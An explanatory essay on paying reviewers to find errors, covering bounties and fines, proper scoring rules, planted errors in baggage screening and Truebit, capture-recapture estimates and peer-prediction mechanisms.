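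The question set was likely to contain many errors, because the organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to give its author's answer. This filter removes easy questions, but it also usually lets through questions with a wrong answer key, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed questions have a wrong key, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%. The organisers' reviewers also did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes.

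The exam shrank from 3,000 questions to 2,500 by April. The organisers removed some questions for reasons other than errors, such as being too easy to answer with a web search, so the drop doesn't show how many errors the bounty found.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, had specialists check a sample of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers later had experts review questions in those fields and in health, and estimated the rate of disagreement at about 18%. Experts can disagree with an answer that is right, so neither figure is an exact error rate. But at rates this high, many faulty questions probably survived the public bounty aimed at finding them.

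The bounty may still have been worth running, since we don't know how many faulty questions would have stayed in the exam without it. A reader who saw only the accepted reports could have judged their precision and the work of checking them, but couldn't have known that so many errors remained.

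## Scoring rules that reward well-founded flags

An employer can decide how sure reviewers should be before they flag, and then work backwards to the fine for a false flag. With a bounty of b and a fine of k, flagging pays when the chance of an error exceeds k/(b + k), so a threshold of t requires

k = b × t/(1 − t).

With a $10 bounty, a threshold of one in six needs a $2 fine, 50% needs $10, and 80% needs $40.

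The threshold t applies to the least promising flag worth sending, so precision across all flags should be higher than t. At a threshold of one in six, a grader with a d′ of 1.28 who cares only about money would flag 57 of the 100 errors and 122 sound steps, a precision of 32%. At 50%, the same grader would flag 14 errors and 8 sound steps. At 80%, the grader would flag just one or two errors, so high thresholds suit only reviewers who can often be sure that a step is wrong.

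AI developers use the same formula to discourage models from guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the threshold and the penalty in a test's instructions. (It pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decline questions when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the 90% threshold, where its accuracy should have been at least 90%.

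### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a missed error costs the employer $30 and checking a flag costs $5. A flag with a chance q of being right saves $30 × q on average, so it is worth checking if q is above one in six, and the right fine is $2. If a missed error costs only $10, the threshold rises to one in two and the fine to $10. The bounties and fines only move money between the employer and the reviewer, and the employer can adjust the flat fee to allow for them.

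False flags often take longer to check than true ones. If disproving one costs $15, the employer gains $25 from a true flag and loses $15 from a false one. The threshold is then 15/40, or 37.5%, and the fine is $6.

When missed errors are very expensive, this calculation can give a threshold below the share of steps that contain errors. If a missed error costs $500 and each check costs $5, the threshold is 1%, but a step has a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone reads it. The employer would then do better to check every step than to pay someone to choose which ones to check.

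The fine can be smaller if writing up a flag takes effort. If that effort is worth $1 per flag, a fine of 80 cents is enough for a threshold of one in six. Reviewers' embarrassment about false alarms also allows a smaller fine, but the employer can't easily measure that embarrassment. The employer can instead start with a small fine and ask reviewers how confident they are in each flag. If even their least confident flags are right much more often than one time in six, the fine is too high.

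Fines become impractical at very high thresholds. With a $10 bounty, a 99% threshold requires a $990 fine. He et al. avoid this by multiplying both payments by 1 − t, where t is the threshold. At 90%, a $1 bounty and a $9 fine set the same threshold as $10 and $90. But smaller stakes give reviewers less reason to be careful. He et al. found that their model had more trouble learning when to decline if the stakes were small throughout training, so they started with the full stakes and reduced them gradually.

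### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

Suppose the adjudicator is sometimes wrong and accepts 10% of false flags. With a $10 bounty and a $2 fine, a false flag then earns $10 one time in ten and loses $2 the other nine times, for an average loss of 80 cents. The threshold for flagging falls from 17% to 0.8/10.8, or about 7%. Raising the fine to $3.33 would restore the 17% threshold.

If the adjudicator accepts more than one in six false flags, reviewers make money on average even from flags they know are false, so flagging everything is profitable, as it is with no fine.

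Wrongly rejecting true flags has the opposite effect. A $40 fine is meant to produce a threshold of 80%, but if the adjudicator rejects one true flag in five, no flag is profitable. Even a reviewer who is certain of each error earns $10 four times for every $40 lost, and so gains nothing on average.

If the adjudicator accepts a fraction a of false flags and rejects a fraction r of true ones, the scheme works only if the threshold t lies between a and 1 − r. Very low and very high thresholds therefore fail when the adjudicator is unreliable. Employers can estimate a and r by sending the adjudicator flags they already know to be true or false.

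### Seven schemes compared

The table applies seven payment schemes to the grader's batch of 1,000 steps, 100 of them wrong. The first four columns of figures assume that the grader cares only about money, that flags take no effort to write, and that the adjudicator is always right. The grader has a d′ of 1.28.

| Scheme | Errors flagged (of 100) | Sound steps flagged (of 900) | Average earnings at d′ = 1.28 | Average earnings at d′ = 1.81 | Earnings without reading |
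| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 bounty | 100 | 900 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $10 bounty, $2 fine | 57 | 122 | $328 | $521 | $0 |
| $10 bounty, $2 refundable deposit | 57 | 122 | $328 | $521 | $0 |
| $10 bounty, at most 100 flags | 41 | 59 | $409 | $561 | $100 |
| $500 bonus for 60 errors with at most 100 false flags | 52 | 100 | $20 | $477 | $0 |
| $30 for serious errors, $5 for minor ones, $2 fine | 46 | 109 | $436 | $588 | $240 |
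| Payment for stated probabilities | 57 | 122 | $158 | $311 | $0 |

With a bounty alone, the grader has no financial reason to read carefully or to leave out nitpicks. The job will also attract people who don't intend to read anything.

A fine for incorrect flags rewards careful reading, but it also makes nitpicks more attractive relative to flags that are doubtful but important, because a nitpick is true and so carries no risk of a fine. The adjudicator therefore has to refuse payment for nitpicks or fine them too.

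A deposit that the grader loses on a false flag has the same effect on the threshold as a fine, but the grader has to put up the money first. Sending all 179 flags at once would tie up $358, more than the grader expects to earn. That may put off people with little cash or little trust in the adjudicator. However, nobody can escape the charge by opening a new account.

A cap of 100 flags makes the grader choose the 100 most suspicious steps, and nobody can lose money. But the grader will use all 100 flags even if the batch contains only 20 errors, and will have to stop at 100 if it contains 300. Each nitpick uses up a flag, but if nitpicks pay $10, a nitpick the grader is sure of is still a better use of a flag than a serious error the grader is only half sure of.

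The threshold bonus gives graders the strongest incentive to get better at telling errors from correct work. A grader with a d′ of 1.28 has about a 4% chance of earning it, compared with 95% at 1.81. But a grader who doesn't expect to improve has almost no reason to try, and one who has already found 60 errors has no reason to continue. Without the limit on false flags, a grader could earn the bonus by flagging everything.

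**Payment by severity.** This row assumes that 20 of the errors are serious and that the grader can tell which 200 steps would contain a serious error if they were wrong. The grader flags those steps when the chance of error is at least 6%, and the others only when it is at least 29%. The grader finds 17 of the 20 serious errors, compared with about 11 under the plain bounty and fine, but finds fewer errors overall. The scheme can pay nothing for nitpicks. However, the $25 gap between the bounties for serious and minor errors gives the grader a reason to exaggerate severity, and flagging all 200 steps unread would earn $240. Raising the fine for those flags to $3.33 would remove that profit.

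With **stated probabilities**, the grader gives a chance of error for every step instead of deciding which to flag. In the table, any chance above one in six counts as a flag, but the employer could choose a different threshold after seeing the reports. Graders lose money on nitpicks if they are asked whether the step contains an error that changes the answer. The main obstacle to taking part is that people may find the payments hard to understand.

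### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A rule that pays for stated probabilities is "proper" if people maximize their average payment by saying what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, or quadratic scoring rule. A grader who states a probability r that a step is wrong gets a score of (r − x)², where x is 1 if the step is wrong and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better.

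Suppose the grader actually believes that the chance of an error is q. The average score is then

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what the grader reports, and the squared term is smallest when r = q, so the grader does best by reporting honestly.

A simple payment would be $10 × [1 − (r − x)²], but a grader who said "10%" for every step without reading would earn $9.10 per step. Carvalho and Larson (2013), in *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process*, note that a proper rule stays proper if the employer adds a constant or multiplies all payments by a positive number. The employer can also subtract an amount that depends on whether the step is wrong, because the grader's report can't change that. Subtracting what "10%" would have earned gives

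payment = $10 × [(0.1 − x)² − (r − x)²].

A grader who reports a 10% chance that a step is wrong now earns nothing. Reporting 50% earns $5.60 if the step is wrong and loses $2.40 if it is correct. Reporting 100% earns $8.10 if the step is wrong and loses $9.90 if it is correct. On average, a grader who is 50% sure the step is wrong gains $1.60 by reporting 50% but loses 90 cents by reporting 100%.

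Adding such payments to an ordinary bounty can change which errors reviewers flag. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, warn that paying people to state a belief about their own choice can change that choice. A reviewer paid to predict whether their flags will be accepted might flag only obvious errors.

### Rules that make reading worthwhile

Honest reports are of little use if the grader hasn't read the work. Under the payment above, reading raises the grader's average pay by $10 per step times the variance of the grader's probabilities. At a d′ of 1.28, that is only $158 for the batch, or about 16 cents per step, because most steps still look about 10% likely to be wrong after the grader has read them.

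Li and colleagues looked for the proper rule that most encourages reading. They had to limit the range of payments, because otherwise an employer could strengthen any rule by multiplying the stakes. Under the best rule for a single yes-or-no question, the reviewer reports only whether the chance of an error is above or below the prevalence. For the grader, one version of this rule is the $10 bounty with the break-even fine of $1.11.

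This rule has the same $10 range as the Brier payment but makes reading worth $478, three times as much. But it is hardly better at encouraging someone who already reads to become sharper. Improving d′ from 1.28 to 1.81 is worth $157 under this rule, $153 under the Brier payment and $193 under a $2 fine. An employer whose reviewers skip pages may therefore need a different fine from one whose reviewers read too superficially.

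The gap between the two rules can be much larger. Li and colleagues show that when the best rule makes reading worth 5% of the maximum payment, the quadratic rule may make it worth as little as 0.25%. Unlike the best rule, though, the quadratic rule doesn't require the employer to know the prevalence.

#### Several criteria

Reviewers usually look for several kinds of mistake. Suppose a referee has to say whether a paper meets each of ten criteria, and half of all papers meet any given one. A careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each criterion. If the employer divides a maximum payment of $100 equally among the criteria, knowing an answer is worth $5 more than guessing it. A careful reading settles one criterion on average, so it adds $5 to the referee's expected payment.

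Li and colleagues' alternative, the max-over-separate rule, bases the whole payment on the criterion where the referee expects to score highest. In practice, the referee can choose which criterion to be paid for. Reading has a 65% chance of settling at least one criterion, and a correct answer is now worth $50 more than a guess, so reading raises the expected payment by about $33. The advantage over separate payments grows in proportion to the number of criteria. When criteria differ or depend on one another, the best rule of this type still provides at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive.

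The rule also pays more for flagging rare mistakes than common ones. Suppose a grader is 80% sure that a proof by induction lacks its base case (the starting point of the argument). With a maximum payment of $100, a correct flag earns $50 more than a guess would. A false flag costs about $6 if one proof in ten lacks a base case, but $33 if four in ten do. The flag is therefore worth $39 on average if the mistake is rare and $33 if it is common.

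When mistakes are rare, a flag placed without reading the step is almost always wrong, so a small fine is enough to discourage it. An employer who prefers a fixed $2 fine could vary the bounty instead. Flagging without reading breaks even at a bounty of $18 if one step in ten contains the mistake, and at $198 if one in 100 does.

A referee who is paid for only one criterion and has found one certain flaw has no financial reason to look for another. Li and colleagues treat reading as a single decision, so this problem doesn't arise in their model. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, let people decide separately how much of the work to do. They found that one of two simple rules always comes within a fixed factor of the best possible result. One rule adds up the payments for each task until they reach a maximum, and the other is an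 all-or-nothing bonus like the $500 one in the table.

They also give the smallest maximum payment that makes a single task worthwhile. If the task takes effort worth c and has a chance p of revealing the answer to a question whose two answers start out equally likely, the maximum must be at least 2c/p. For example, if checking a lemma takes $5 worth of effort and settles the question half the time, the employer must be able to pay $20 for a correct answer, with $10 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

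### Evidence from classrooms

Researchers have tried some of these ideas in peer grading, in which students review one another's homework and are graded on their reviews. According to Hartline and colleagues, Li's group began looking for better rules because students put too little effort into reviewing under the quadratic rule. *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) reports that when most homework was of similar quality, students could guess its marks and had little reason to read it.

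*ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) is the closest thing to a test of Li and colleagues' rules. Wu and Hartline used GPT-4 to compare each of 628 peer reviews from three university classes with the instructor's review of the same homework, then scored the students' comments by several rules. One rule might guard against nitpicks because it ignored topics with few distinct points, such as length or clarity, which students can comment on without much effort.

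Scores from this rule correlated more strongly with students' overall course grades than the instructors' marks for the written reviews did. The rank correlations were 0.59 to 0.65 for the rule's scores and 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructors' marks. Each class had only 12 to 24 reviewers, so these figures are imprecise.

The max-over-separate rule measured the quality of numerical reviews less well than an average of quadratic scores did. In two classes, its correlations with the instructor's marks were 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.84 and 0.72 for the average. A rule that bases the whole score on one criterion can give a good reviewer a bad mark by chance, so it may encourage effort but still seem unfair afterwards.

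Wu and Hartline scored reviews that students had already written, so their study can't show whether any rule would have made students read more carefully.

### Reviewers who avoid risk

Fines may drive away careful people as well as careless ones. *CrowdGrader* (de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, 2013) describes a peer-grading website of the same name that at first gave students no credit for reviewing if their marks were no more accurate than random ones. On each assignment, some honest, motivated students got very low scores or even zero, and they were unhappy that their work had earned nothing. The problem was worst when most homework deserved full marks, because random marks were then fairly accurate. The researchers switched to a more generous rule. Security platforms also avoided charging for false reports, partly for fear of losing good reporters.

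People who stay may become too cautious. If a grader feels a $2 loss as strongly as a $4 gain, the threshold for flagging rises from 17% to 29%. At a d′ of 1.28, the grader would then flag 36 errors instead of 57. Halving the fine would correct this, but to choose the right fine, the employer would need to know how strongly each grader dislikes losses.

Risk aversion also distorts stated probabilities. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 75% sure of an event and can earn up to $100 under the quadratic rule. An honest report pays $93.75 if the event happens and $43.75 if it doesn't, or $81.25 on average. Saying "50%" pays $75 whatever happens, and a cautious enough person will prefer that.

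Because most steps are sound, a grader paid by this rule who moved their answer towards 50% would usually overstate the chance of error. Under the adjusted payment above, the safe answer is "10%", so a cautious grader would instead understate serious suspicions.

Liu and Saona show how to correct the payments if the employer knows how risk-averse the person is. The best rule for a yes-or-no question still depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below the prevalence, but the payment amounts change.

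*The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes another solution, which is to offer a fixed prize and give more accurate reports a better chance of winning it. Because there are only two possible payments, even a cautious person should maximize the chance of getting the larger one, which means reporting honestly.

People don't always report their true beliefs under scoring rules that reward honesty. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found that when participants received full information about these incentives, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. People were most truthful when they didn't see the numbers behind the payments. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), reports that the false answers leaned towards the centre. An employer may therefore get better probabilities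 by truthfully telling reviewers that honesty pays best than by showing them a table of payments.

Risk matters less when each reviewer makes many small bets. In the $2 fine scheme, the grader's earnings of $328 would typically vary by about $54 from batch to batch, so a loss on the whole batch is very unlikely. A referee with one doubtful objection to one paper faces much more risk relative to the expected reward.

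#### Penalties without fines

An employer can also avoid fines by paying people to admit that they aren't sure. Under the rule in Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2014), a worker's bonus depends on a few questions, mixed in with the rest, whose answers the employer already knows. In one example with three such questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents, doubles with each correct answer, stays the same for "I'm not sure", and falls to zero after any wrong answer. Answering raises the expected bonus only if the worker is more than 50% sure. Someone who guesses on three yes-or-no questions earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that pays for each question separately.

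Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received an ordinary payment per correct answer, 35 could skip questions under the double-or-nothing rule, and 35 could also say how confident they were. The new rules produced fewer errors among the attempted answers, at a similar or lower cost in most tasks, and no worker complained. Majority votes across several workers also had fewer errors in most cases under the double-or-nothing rule than under ordinary pay.

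But the workers on ordinary pay had no option to skip, so the improvement may have come from that option rather than the payment rule. The rule could also be harsh in a long review. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of 20 planted items and answers them all has only a 12% chance of keeping any bonus. An employer could avoid this by paying for each item separately, with a smaller reward for "not sure" than for a correct answer, though that pays more to people who guess.

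#### Tentative doubts

Even a well-chosen fine will deter referees from raising some useful doubts. A referee who sees only a 10% chance that a paper's data are wrong may stay quiet, even though another referee may share the suspicion or the author may be able to settle the matter in a minute.

The simplest remedy is to let reviewers list their doubts separately, with neither a bounty nor a fine. Some reviewers will probably do this, since the grader on a flat fee flagged half the errors for no extra money. The employer can read the list when there is time and give more attention to doubts that several reviewers share. But the employer can't pay the full bounty for doubts that turn out to be right, because reviewers could then put everything on the list and avoid the fine.

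Reviewers can be paid a small amount for doubts if they are also fined a small amount for wrong ones. Suppose an ordinary flag earns $10 if right and loses $2 if wrong, while a doubt earns $2 if right and loses 25 cents if wrong. A reviewer who cares only about money should then submit a step as a doubt if they think it has an 11% to 18% chance of being wrong, and as a flag if the chance is higher. An unread step has a 10% chance of being wrong, so listing steps at random would still lose money on average.

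## Paying reviewers when the true errors are unknown

Fines, bonuses and payments for stated probabilities all require someone to know whether a step is wrong, but usually nobody checks the steps a reviewer doesn't flag. An employer can learn more by planting some errors, or by giving the same work to several people and comparing their reports.

### Planted errors

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong and the employer secretly makes another 40 wrong, so the bounty covers five times as many errors. With a $10 bounty and a $2 fine, a grader with a d′ of 1.28 who cares only about money would earn about $84 from the batch, compared with less than $2 without the planted errors. If checking every step a second time raised d′ to 1.81, it would add $104 to the grader's earnings instead of $11.

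Earnings rise more than fivefold because the grader also flags more readily when errors are common. The grader would find three or four of the 10 real errors instead of probably none, but would also flag about 44 sound steps instead of one or two. Flagging pays when a step has at least a one in six chance of being wrong, but most of that chance now comes from errors the employer already knows about. Once the employer sets those aside, the least promising flag has only about a 4% chance of being a real error. Raising the fine to about $10.40 would restore the grader's original threshold for flagging, and the grader would then earn about $8.

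Planted errors also help estimate how many errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimated hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. If the same reviewer found six real errors, the batch probably contained about eight, so about two remain. An interval half as wide would take about 160 planted errors.

To estimate false alarms, the employer can include steps that experts have confirmed as sound. A reviewer who flags 3 of 60 of these steps has an estimated false-alarm rate of 5%, though the true rate could be from 2% to 14%. Together with the 75% hit rate, that gives a d′ of about 2.3. The employer can also use the sound steps to test the adjudicator, who should reject all three flags.

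### Ann, Bob and the till

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) uses deliberately planted lapses to solve the problem of paying someone whose only job is to check. In the 2010 draft, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't.

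Suppose counting takes $5 worth of effort and Ann takes money one night in ten. Rahman's formula would pay Bob $50 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about $5.56 for correctly reporting no mismatch. If Bob counts, he earns $10 on average, or $5 after subtracting the effort. If he gives the same answer every night without counting, he also averages $5, so slightly higher payments would make counting worthwhile.

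If Ann took money only one night in 100, the payment for a mismatch would have to rise to $500. Planting fewer errors requires larger rewards, and Rahman acknowledges that real employers can pay only a limited amount.

Unlike a bounty, this contract pays for a correct report that nothing is wrong, so someone who checks sound work carefully still earns something. But Bob loses his pay if he reports a real shortage on a night when Ann took nothing, so an employer who used the contract for reviewing would have to pay for confirmed natural errors as well.

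In Rahman's model, a monitor always sees the truth if they look and learns nothing if they don't. The contract therefore gives reviewers a reason to look, but it may do little for a reviewer who reads closely and still can't recognise the error. It also depends on secrecy, because a reviewer can collect the money without reading if the person who plants the errors tells them where the errors are.

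### Threats in airport baggage

Many airports show their baggage screeners fake threats. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and when the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that airports do this to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance.

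*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.2 million of these artificial threats, shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage.

Screeners who did better on the artificial threats also did better in the covert tests. Those whose hit rate on artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item. A screener who would otherwise catch 79%, the average in the covert tests, would catch about 85% with odds that much higher. Planted errors can therefore help an employer identify the better reviewers. They are a less reliable guide to how many real errors get through, because screeners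 caught a larger share of the artificial threats than of the smuggled items.

Even ranking reviewers takes a lot of planted errors. At first, the airport needed about 93 artificial threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last six months it needed 189, because hit rates had risen, so screeners differed less and chance affected their ranking more. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 threats per screener. A reviewer who meets five planted errors a week would need more than seven months to see 159.

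The airport's records had no usable count of false alarms, so the researchers couldn't calculate d′. They suggest using complete images of bags, some with a threat and some known to be harmless.

### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

Artificial threats could improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed students where it was after each one, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250. False alarms stayed below about 2%. The students received course credit and no bounty, so the planted targets improved detection without any change in pay.

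In a later experiment with two rare targets, a T and an O, planting raised the hit rate on the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. But when all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at the items that resembled the target they had met most often, which may explain why. Similarly, a reviewer whose employer plants only sign errors may get better at finding sign errors but no better at noticing a missing assumption.

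Becker and colleagues think the planted targets improved sensitivity, but there were too few false alarms to calculate d′, and a lower criterion might explain part of the gain. The eye movements are better evidence that the students changed how they searched.

### Planted errors that give themselves away

If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, the employer will underestimate how many errors the reviewer misses. Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, and finds six natural errors. The employer would estimate that two remain, when the likely number is six.

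Reviewers can also learn to recognise which errors were planted. In baggage X-rays, some artificial threats seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also remember images they have seen before, which could explain some of the rise in hit rates that Buser and colleagues found. In a proof, a change of notation or an unusually clumsy sentence could reveal a planted error. A reviewer paid to find planted errors may therefore become good at detecting edits without getting any better at checking mathematics.

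One remedy is to have several people insert mistakes that earlier reviewers caught in similar work. These will look more natural, but they will still be easier to find than average, because someone has already found them. The employer can also compare how often reviewers find new and reused errors. If reviewers find a much larger share of the reused ones, they probably recognise them.

The employer must also make sure that no planted error stays in the finished work. It is safest to plant errors only in a copy, keep a list of them, and publish from the original. An author who revises the copy may change later steps to fit a planted error, so the employer should reveal the planted errors before the author revises. The reviewer also has to look again after finding a planted error. At the European airport, screeners had to inspect the bag again without the artificial threat, since it could also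 have contained a real one.

Rahman mentions a safer test, in which a worker does something harmless, such as changing the colour of their socks, and the monitor has to report it. Similarly, an employer could plant an odd but harmless label in a diagram. Finding it would show that the reviewer looked at the page, but not that they followed the argument.

### Forced errors in Truebit

In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) designed Truebit, a system in which planted errors would be the main reason to check answers. It was meant to let users of Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain, pay strangers to run large computations. One participant, the solver, submits an answer, and others, the verifiers, can check and challenge it. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that a bug bounty alone wouldn't be enough, because verifiers won't check if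 they don't expect to find mistakes.

Truebit would therefore force the solver to submit a wrong answer on about one in every 1,000 tasks, chosen at random, and pay a jackpot to any verifier who challenged it. If checking a task costs $1, the average jackpot must be at least $1,000. Verifiers put down a deposit, which they lose if they challenge a correct answer, so challenging everything loses money.

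The design also deals with the risk of leaving errors in. The solver has to commit to both a right answer and a wrong one before finding out which to submit. When a verifier challenges a forced error, the solver must reveal the right answer, and the customer receives that instead.

But the income would be very irregular. A verifier who checked 1,000 tasks would have a 37% chance of encountering no forced errors. The total jackpot would halve with each additional challenger, to stop one person from claiming it under several names. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would have to pay a tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation, and thought that setting the right rate would require some experimentation.

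Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, later proposed an alternative because they thought forced errors made it too hard for participants to tell whether checking would be profitable. At least two randomly chosen people would do each computation and share a steady fee. Each would also have to prove that they had done the work themselves, because two answers are worth little more than one if the second person copied the first.

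### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Having two independent reviewers also lets us estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists count fish in much the same way, using a method called capture–recapture. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 confirmed errors and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, then 15 is half of the total, which must be about 30. In general,

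estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both.

The two reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. This estimate is rough, especially when the overlap is small. If they had found seven errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 43 rather than 30.

The calculation works only if the second reviewer is no more likely to catch the errors the first one found than the errors the first one missed. That is rarely true, because some errors are obvious to everyone. Suppose a document has 20 obvious errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 16 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of about 24, which suggests that the pair missed fewer than one error. They actually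 missed about 16, nearly all of them subtle.

Shared training has a similar effect, because errors that neither reviewer knows enough to recognise won't appear in either report or in the estimate. This problem is likely to be especially bad when both readings are by the same AI model. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on the algebra and the other on the prose, because their reports will then hardly overlap.

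Planted errors can show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 30 of 40, and what one catches is unrelated to what the other catches, they should have 22 or 23 in common. An overlap of 28 would suggest that they do tend to miss the same ones, so the employer should expect more undiscovered errors than the formula gives.

The bounty can distort a capture–recapture estimate, which depends on the overlap between two reviewers' reports. If only the first person to report an error gets paid, a second reviewer who finds it has little reason to write it up, and the overlap shrinks. A bonus for errors that nobody else found would also shrink the overlap, because it would encourage reviewers to skip the obvious ones. An employer who wants to use capture–recapture should pay both reviewers in full when they report the same error.

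### Paying for agreement

Sometimes an adjudicator can't tell which reviewer is right, or would charge too much to find out. An employer can then pay reviewers according to how well their reports match, which economists call peer prediction. A simple payment for matching would fail when errors are rare, because two reviewers who never reported an error would always agree.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a mechanism that corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers judge some of the same proofs, and each also judges some that the other doesn't see.

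1. For a proof that both judged, the employer credits each reviewer with $10 if their verdicts match.
2. The employer then takes the proofs that only one of them judged, and works out how often a random verdict from one reviewer would match a random verdict from the other.
3. The employer deducts that share of $10 from each reviewer, whether or not they agreed on the shared proof.

If half the proofs are faulty and each reviewer is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of shared proofs (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). Randomly picked verdicts match half the time, so each reviewer earns $1.80 per proof on average. Two reviewers who call everything sound always agree, but their randomly picked verdicts always match too, so they earn nothing. A reviewer who guesses while the other reads also earns nothing on average. If the effort of reading a proof is worth less than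 $1.80, each reviewer does best to read, as long as the other does.

Under this payment, a reviewer can lose money by reporting a flaw that others miss. In the example, a match earns $5 after the deduction and a mismatch loses $5. If only one reviewer in five would spot a certain flaw, reporting it loses $3 on average and keeping quiet earns $3. Some mechanisms divide the payment for a match by how common the verdict is, so agreeing on an uncommon verdict pays more. If reviewers call 5% of proofs faulty, agreeing on "faulty" then pays 19 times as much as agreeing on "sound", and reporting the flaw becomes worthwhile. But a reviewer still gains nothing by reporting a flaw if other reviewers are no more likely to flag that proof than any other.

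#### Agreement without reading

Reviewers can also agree on something unrelated to errors. Suppose half the proofs are longer than a page, and both reviewers call only those proofs faulty. Their verdicts always match, while random verdicts would match only half the time, so each reviewer earns $5 per proof without reading any of them, nearly three times what careful reviewers earn.

Gao and colleagues proved that this problem has no general solution if the employer sees only the reviewers' reports and doesn't know in advance what patterns to expect in them. Under any payment scheme with these limits, there are situations in which every reviewer would be better off reporting something easy to observe, such as length or formatting, than looking for errors. This is because the scheme rewards agreement regardless of what the reviewers agree about.

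Something close to this happened in a class of 83 students whose marks for reviewing depended on agreement with their classmates. By the 13th homework, 60% of the students were giving full marks to everything they graded, according to *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*. Conscientious students had reason to join in, because an accurate low mark now counted against them.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. In *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2013) scored reviews by comparing them in pairs, and got more accurate reviews than from people with no direct incentive. They also cite an experiment by Huang and Fu in which people answered more accurately when told their pay depended on similarity to other people's answers than when told it depended on matching experts' answers. But Carvalho and colleagues assume that reviewers can't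 communicate. Permanent employees and students who grade one another for a whole term have far more opportunity to agree on a shortcut.

### Occasional expert checks

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which an expert judges a random share of the work, and reviewers earn money for agreeing with the expert on that share and a flat fee for the rest. Suppose reading a proof takes $3 worth of effort, and agreeing with the expert earns $50. A careful reviewer agrees 80% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, so reading a proof the expert checks raises a reviewer's expected pay by $15. If the expert checks at least one proof in five, reading is worth the effort whatever the other reviewers do.

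The employer might be able to reduce the number of checks by also paying reviewers for agreeing with each other on the unchecked proofs. If the other reviewers all read carefully, the expert needs to check only about 9% of proofs. But if they all judge by length, they earn $5 for each unchecked proof. The expert would then have to check 34% of proofs before the reviewers would be better off if they all read, and 40% before any one reviewer would be better off reading while the others still judged by length.

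Gao and colleagues proved that, for every mechanism they knew of that pays reviewers for agreeing, making careful reading the best arrangement for all reviewers takes at least as many expert checks as the flat fee does. Agreement payments can reduce the number of checks only if the employer trusts reviewers not to coordinate. The proof covers the number of expert checks but not the size of the payments, so it suits course marks better than cash bounties.

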